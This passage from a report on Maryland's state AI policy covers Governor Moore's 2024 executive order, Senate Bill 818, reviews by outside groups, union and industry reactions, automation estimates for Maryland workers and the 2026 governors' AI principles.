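Guidance published with the policy tells each agency to appoint an AI lead, according to Chambers. Stitt had told Oklahoma's agencies to do much the same in 2023. BABL AI's *Maryland Governor Issues Executive Order to Promote Responsible Use of AI* reports that Maryland's technology department updated the guidance in January 2026 and described it as a living framework. The new version still emphasises risk assessment, continuous monitoring and staff training.

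Separate interim guidance covers generative AI. The roadmap dates it to 2024 and Chambers to 9 May 2025, which may be when the state revised it. Staff may experiment with commercial tools but must not use them for sensitive decisions about a person's benefits, hiring, professional credentials or rights. The guidance therefore bars a Maryland caseworker from asking a public chatbot to judge an application, which Moore's order had not done.

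In 2026 the Maryland General Assembly created the Maryland AI Partnership within the state university system. The partnership includes a fellowship in public services and a lab to help agencies, which provide a permanent way to carry out the order's idea of bringing in university specialists for short projects. The legislature gave the partnership until 1 December 2026 to develop a strategic plan.

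### Results in the other states

California published its risk report in November 2023. Its guidelines on buying and using generative AI followed in March 2024, two months after Newsom's deadline. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* also lists vendor partnerships from May 2024, a workforce report from July and a guide for state agencies from February 2025. California had finished more work by then than Maryland had.

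Pennsylvania tested ChatGPT with 54 state employees at first and later with as many as 125. The Governor's Office reported that participants saved an average of 105 minutes on the day they had most recently used it. Participants estimated the savings themselves, and the average covers only days when they used the tool, so it does not measure how much time the state saved overall.

Virginia's main result was the approval system. Youngkin's administration also issued education guidelines for schools, colleges and universities. The Virginia Governor's Office said standards for state and local police would follow shortly.

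In New Jersey, an early product was a course for state employees from InnovateUS, which now trains Maryland's staff too. The two AI trials that Oklahoma has completed ended within about two months of Stitt's order, so his task force probably had little to do with them.

### Moore's policy in 2026

Moore's 2024 order dealt mainly with how Maryland's agencies used AI. On 22 September 2026 he announced a framework that also covered how companies develop AI and how governments should regulate it. The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* (2026) says the framework's principles centre on communities, workers and children, and presents them as a response to the absence of federal guardrails. Wood's *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate* (2026) reports Moore as saying that Marylanders deserved protection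 for their "rights, privacy, and dignity". Binding rules for private companies would still need legislation.

Nine days later, Moore said that elements of his 2024 order were "antiquated now". In ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026), he explained that operations might change but his values would not. This fits what had happened in Maryland, where Senate Bill 818 and the Responsible AI Policy had superseded much of the order's administrative setup, while the State of Maryland's *Using AI Responsibly* still gives the order's six principles as the starting point for state policy.

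ABC News reported that, within about a month, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had issued executive orders or taken other steps to set standards for AI. In California and Virginia, these steps added to programmes that Newsom and Youngkin had begun in 2023 by regulating their own agencies. Moore's actions included an executive order with new rules for data centres, and he asked legislators to repeal a tax exemption for them.

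Federal policy made it riskier for states to regulate private companies. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Chambers. In March 2026, his administration recommended that federal law override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Senate Bill 818 seems an unlikely target because it governs Maryland's own agencies, whereas a state law that put duties on AI developers would be at much greater risk.

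Moore, who chairs the National Governors Association, argued the states' case through a bipartisan council he led with Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah. On 22 November 2026 the association published the council's principles for governing AI. In the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), Moore says "humans must stay in control" and workers should have a voice in how employers introduce AI.

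The four governors proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development, while states keep the freedom to protect their residents and govern how people use AI. They wanted safeguards based on evidence and reviewed regularly, help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and rules that don't favour large companies over small ones. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'Humans must stay in control'* that they also called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. They urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with the states on national standards.

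## What did outside commentators say about Maryland's approach?

Outside reviewers liked the aims of Wes Moore's order, but they often chose other states as models. Maryland won more praise once its legislature passed Senate Bill 818 and its agencies began building AI tools. The sharpest criticism, in 2026, was about jobs, which the order had treated as a subject for study.

### The Center for Democracy & Technology's review

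In January 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology, published a review of AI executive orders from 13 states and Washington, D.C. StateScoop's *Analysis of state AI orders reveals care, inconsistency* reports four trends that Madeliene Dwyer, the policy analyst behind the review, found in them:

- States generally wrote their own definitions of AI, and only a few used the federal one.
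- Governors acknowledged that AI could cause harm.
- They suggested that agencies start with pilots.
- They put governance and planning ahead of widespread use.

Moore's order follows the last three trends but not the first, since he adopted the federal definition.

Dwyer wrote that only Maryland, Oregon and Washington explicitly made civil rights a priority. She cited Maryland's fairness principle, which requires the state to take steps against bias to avoid discrimination. The difference between these three states and the rest is small, because New Jersey's order also mentions civil rights and Pennsylvania's directs agencies to test for bias.

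Dwyer picked the orders from California, Pennsylvania and Washington as models for other states. California told its agencies to seek ethical outcomes for marginalised communities and to list their uses of AI. Pennsylvania said its rules should not overburden staff and users or obstruct public services. StateScoop's *Breaking down states’ AI executive orders* cites Washington's explicit mention of civil rights as an example of good practice.

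Maryland had done the same as Washington on civil rights, so the choice between those two was probably close. California has a clearer advantage over Maryland because Moore's order did not require an inventory, and officials can't check a tool for discrimination if they don't know an agency is using it.

### Maryland's order against CDT's recommendations

Dwyer made seven recommendations and told StateScoop that the most important was "robust" risk management, including monitoring before and after an agency deploys a system. *CDT's Spotlight on State Level AI Initiatives* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists public transparency as another priority. The table compares Moore's order with five of CDT's points.

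| Recommendation | Moore's order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent definitions of AI | Uses the federal definition | Met |
| Senior officials, such as privacy and data chiefs, in the governing body | Gives both a seat on the AI Subcabinet | Met |
| Pilots with clear goals and safeguards | Asks for a way to test safely and a playbook, but sets no goals | Planned |
| Monitoring before and after deployment | Asks for timelines for risk assessments and continuous monitoring | Planned |
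| Public transparency | Says the state should disclose its AI use, but requires no inventory | Partly met |

Moore met the recommendations that needed only a definition or a list of members, and left the Subcabinet to work out those that required agencies to test and monitor their systems.

That delay left agencies free to adopt the kind of tool that worried Dwyer most, an AI system that decides who gets benefits and passes over the people who need them most.

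CDT was more enthusiastic about Senate Bill 818. In February 2025 it cited the Maryland law and New York's SB 7543 as important examples for other states because both required impact assessments and strong reporting. WashU Law's guide *Government Use of AI* also describes the two laws as "more comprehensive approaches" and notes that many other bills on government AI only call for reports, pilots or task forces.

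New York was stricter about timing. It requires an assessment before an agency deploys a system, while Maryland gave agencies until at least the end of 2026 to complete their first assessments.

### Code for America's assessments

Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services, assessed how ready each state was to use AI. The 2025 edition rated states as early, developing, established or advanced. It covered leadership and governance, capacity building, and technical infrastructure, according to Government Technology's *Govt. AI Assessment Ranks States’ Readiness, Adoption Levels*.

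Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* placed most states at the early or developing levels. When Code for America (2025) announced the results that July, it named New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Utah as examples of leading states, but not Maryland.

Maryland did better the following year. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) lists it among seven leading states, along with New Jersey, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Utah and Vermont. Their common features included strong executive leadership, AI labs or sandboxes, and pilots with documented evaluations.

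Maryland had made progress by then, but Code for America (2026) was also using a new rubric. *Nearly All States Have Piloted AI but Value Is Unclear* (Government Technology, 2026) lists its four stages as readiness, piloting, implementation and impact. California and Virginia are not among the seven, although their governors' orders were more demanding than Moore's. Code for America judged states' capacity to use and govern AI, which is different from how strict their rules are.

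Government Technology also reports that very few states had a way to measure the public value of their AI. Maryland's summer food benefits chatbot is an example. Bell, Maffeo and Mo (2026) told state senators in *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that about 17,000 people had used it since June 2025, for 48,000 interactions. Those users are a small share of the people who received the benefit, and the figures don't show whether the chatbot solved the users' problems.

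The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* cites Maryland as an example of helpful government AI. The state's Department of Labor is working with academic researchers to test whether AI can train staff and help caseworkers with complex paperwork. Bell and colleagues list the federation's fellows among the people helping Maryland with AI, so its assessment is not fully independent.

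### Legislators and the press in January 2024

Senator Katie Fry Hester called the order "vision setting" and told The Baltimore Banner that she agreed with its direction and tone. She thought that if the state avoided AI, it would miss out on benefits such as ways to defend its infrastructure from cyberattacks. But she wanted agencies to protect personal data and guard against bias first, and to experiment "in a safe sandbox".

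Delegate Anne Kaiser, who co-chaired the joint technology committee with Hester, also welcomed the announcement. She told Maryland Matters that people would need to make sure Moore and his administration stayed focused on the subject. Hester and Kaiser were both Democrats, like Moore, so their support is not surprising, but they had doubts about whether he would follow through.

Reporters focused on missing details. The Washington Post's *Maryland looks to harness AI for government use with executive order* (2024) noted that Moore had not specified how the state intended to use AI. Maryland Matters added that officials still had to decide what data AI tools might collect from residents and how to disclose and protect it.

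The outlet also noted that the announcement did not immediately address police use of AI, as Glenn Youngkin's order did ten days later.

Maryland's record on large computer projects was another reason for caution. Hester said the state had spent $800 million over five years upgrading its social services systems, and she estimated that about 40% of its remaining systems still needed work.

### Advocates and business groups on Senate Bill 818

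The ACLU of Maryland and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that campaigns for privacy, seem to have said little publicly about Moore's order. Neither group appears in the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) for Senate Bill 818 or in its list for the House version, and no union appears in either list.

The Maryland Catholic Conference supported the bill, and the NAACP supported it with amendments. So did Moore's technology department, which sent Nishant Shah to testify.

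Economic Action Maryland, a consumer rights group, called the bill an important first step. In *Testimony to the Senate Education Energy and the Environment Committee*, its director, White (2024), suggested that the Subcabinet also bring in advocates for consumers, civil rights, fair housing and privacy. Legislators gave these advocates no seats and added only one member, another official.

Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland argued that the bill went further than the task forces in many other states. Yelin (2024) had worked with Hester on the research behind the bill, so he was partly defending his own work.

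TechNet (2024), which represents technology executives, called the intent of SB818 "laudable" but suggested limiting the inventory to high-risk systems. Senators had made much the same change by the time Hester testified later that month. In the Maryland General Assembly's *Testimony in Support of SB818* (2024), she says the amendments limited inventories and impact assessments to AI that affects people's rights or safety, and greatly reduced the bill's estimated cost.

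The Security Industry Association, a trade group for makers of security products, still objected to the bill. In *SIA Concerns with Senate Bill 818* (2024), it argued that one definition was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet. The association also questioned whether agencies had the expertise to carry out impact assessments.

It suggested that an executive order might work better because officials could change it more easily as the technology developed. That is an advantage, but a later governor could cancel an order just as easily, and the final Act keeps some flexibility by leaving details to regulations.

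Legislators preferred a statute. The Maryland Senate voted 45–0 for the bill, and the House passed its own version 137–0.

EPIC commented in 2025, when Hester proposed rules for private companies that use AI in important decisions. EPIC's *(Maryland) S.B. 936* supports the bill only with amendments. As first written, the bill covered AI that was the "principal basis" for a decision or changed its outcome. EPIC warned that a company could escape the rules by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations.

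Senate Bill 818 largely avoids this problem in state government because it covers AI that serves as *a* basis for a decision, even if a caseworker makes the final choice.

### What unions wanted

Unions became more involved when the debate turned to private employers and union members' jobs. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, under Hester's private-sector bill. In February 2026, AFL-CIO representative Donna S. Edwards told a Senate committee that employers should negotiate with workers over how they use AI, and that state agencies should consult unions before adopting it. Under Moore's order, unions had only a possible role in the workforce study.

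News From The States' *State employee union decries pay, staffing in new report* (2026) describes a survey released in August by AFSCME, which represents many state employees. A majority of the office workers who responded had concerns about AI in their jobs. AFSCME Maryland's *State of Respect* calls the order's principles and the administration's commitments on AI "promising". It also asks the state to bargain over AI guardrails and update its AI inventory in real time.

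One of them, an assistant office manager at the state's property assessment agency, said the AI that helps process deeds made many mistakes and had slowed the work down. The manager also said that, because of the program, the agency had stopped replacing clerical workers who left. This is one employee's account, but it describes how AI could reduce the number of state jobs without layoffs. AFSCME says the administration had committed to using AI without displacing state workers.

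### A plan for displaced workers

On 4 September 2026, reporters from Spotlight on Maryland, a project of two television stations and The Baltimore Sun, asked Moore what his plan was for people who lose their jobs to AI. He said there was reason to be concerned and spoke of guardrails, community involvement and a role for governors. According to WBFF's *Moore says Marylanders have reason to be concerned about AI* (2026), he gave no plan for protecting workers, no level of job losses at which the state would step in, and no goal for limiting losses. His office did not answer follow-up questions about jobs and spending.

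WBFF also reported that 39.6% of Maryland's workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, the largest share of any state. The figure comes from research by the state's own innovation team, which used large language models to rate whether AI could do the tasks in each occupation and combined those ratings with 2023 federal data on occupations.

The project estimated what AI could do, not what employers will choose to do with it, so the 39.6% figure is not a forecast of job losses. The figure also counts every worker in a high-risk occupation, including those whose own jobs involve tasks that AI does badly. The team called the work preliminary and said it did not represent the administration's position.

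A 2024 U.S. Treasury study, which Bell and colleagues showed to senators, produced a lower figure, classing 29.5% of Maryland's workers as highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could automate, assist or reshape many of their tasks. The ten-percentage-point difference shows how much these estimates depend on the method. Both studies rank Maryland first among the states, but in the Treasury's it leads Utah by only 1.4 points.

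So far the state has responded mainly with training. Moore's administration announced $4 million for workforce programmes connected to AI and other new technologies. In July 2026 Maryland awarded $1.23 million to train nearly 600 people, about $2,000 each, in industries such as life sciences and defence. Maryland also joined RAISE US, a nonprofit effort to prepare workforce systems for AI.

These programmes may help the people who take part, but they are very small compared with either estimate. They also don't establish what support the state would give someone who lost their job.

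The 2025 roadmap set a December 2025 target for recommendations on the wider workforce. Two months after that date, the Department of Labor still listed its analysis of AI's effects on workers as ongoing. Its study of job postings had already found fewer entry-level openings. Spotlight on Maryland's criticism was therefore fair, although Moore named workers as one of the main concerns of the AI framework he announced later in September.

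CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected to a Maryland bill that would have required assessments of automation when companies cut jobs. It argued that layoffs often have several causes and that the bill would raise costs without doing much for displaced workers. CCIA preferred incentives for retraining.

### Objections to the governors' principles

People who did not want states to regulate AI criticized the principles that Moore and other governors published in November 2026. In *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) objected that the governors were demanding a say in regulating a technology they admitted they did not fully understand.

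Limited expertise is a good reason for governors to be careful about writing technical rules for AI developers. It is a weaker argument against state rules on AI in hiring, benefits or policing, where officials need to understand the decision as well as the software. The governors had also proposed independent safety reviews of advanced models, which would not rely on the governors' own knowledge.

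WBFF quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, as saying that political leaders "should be much more concerned about whether humanity will survive it" and whether society could survive mass unemployment.
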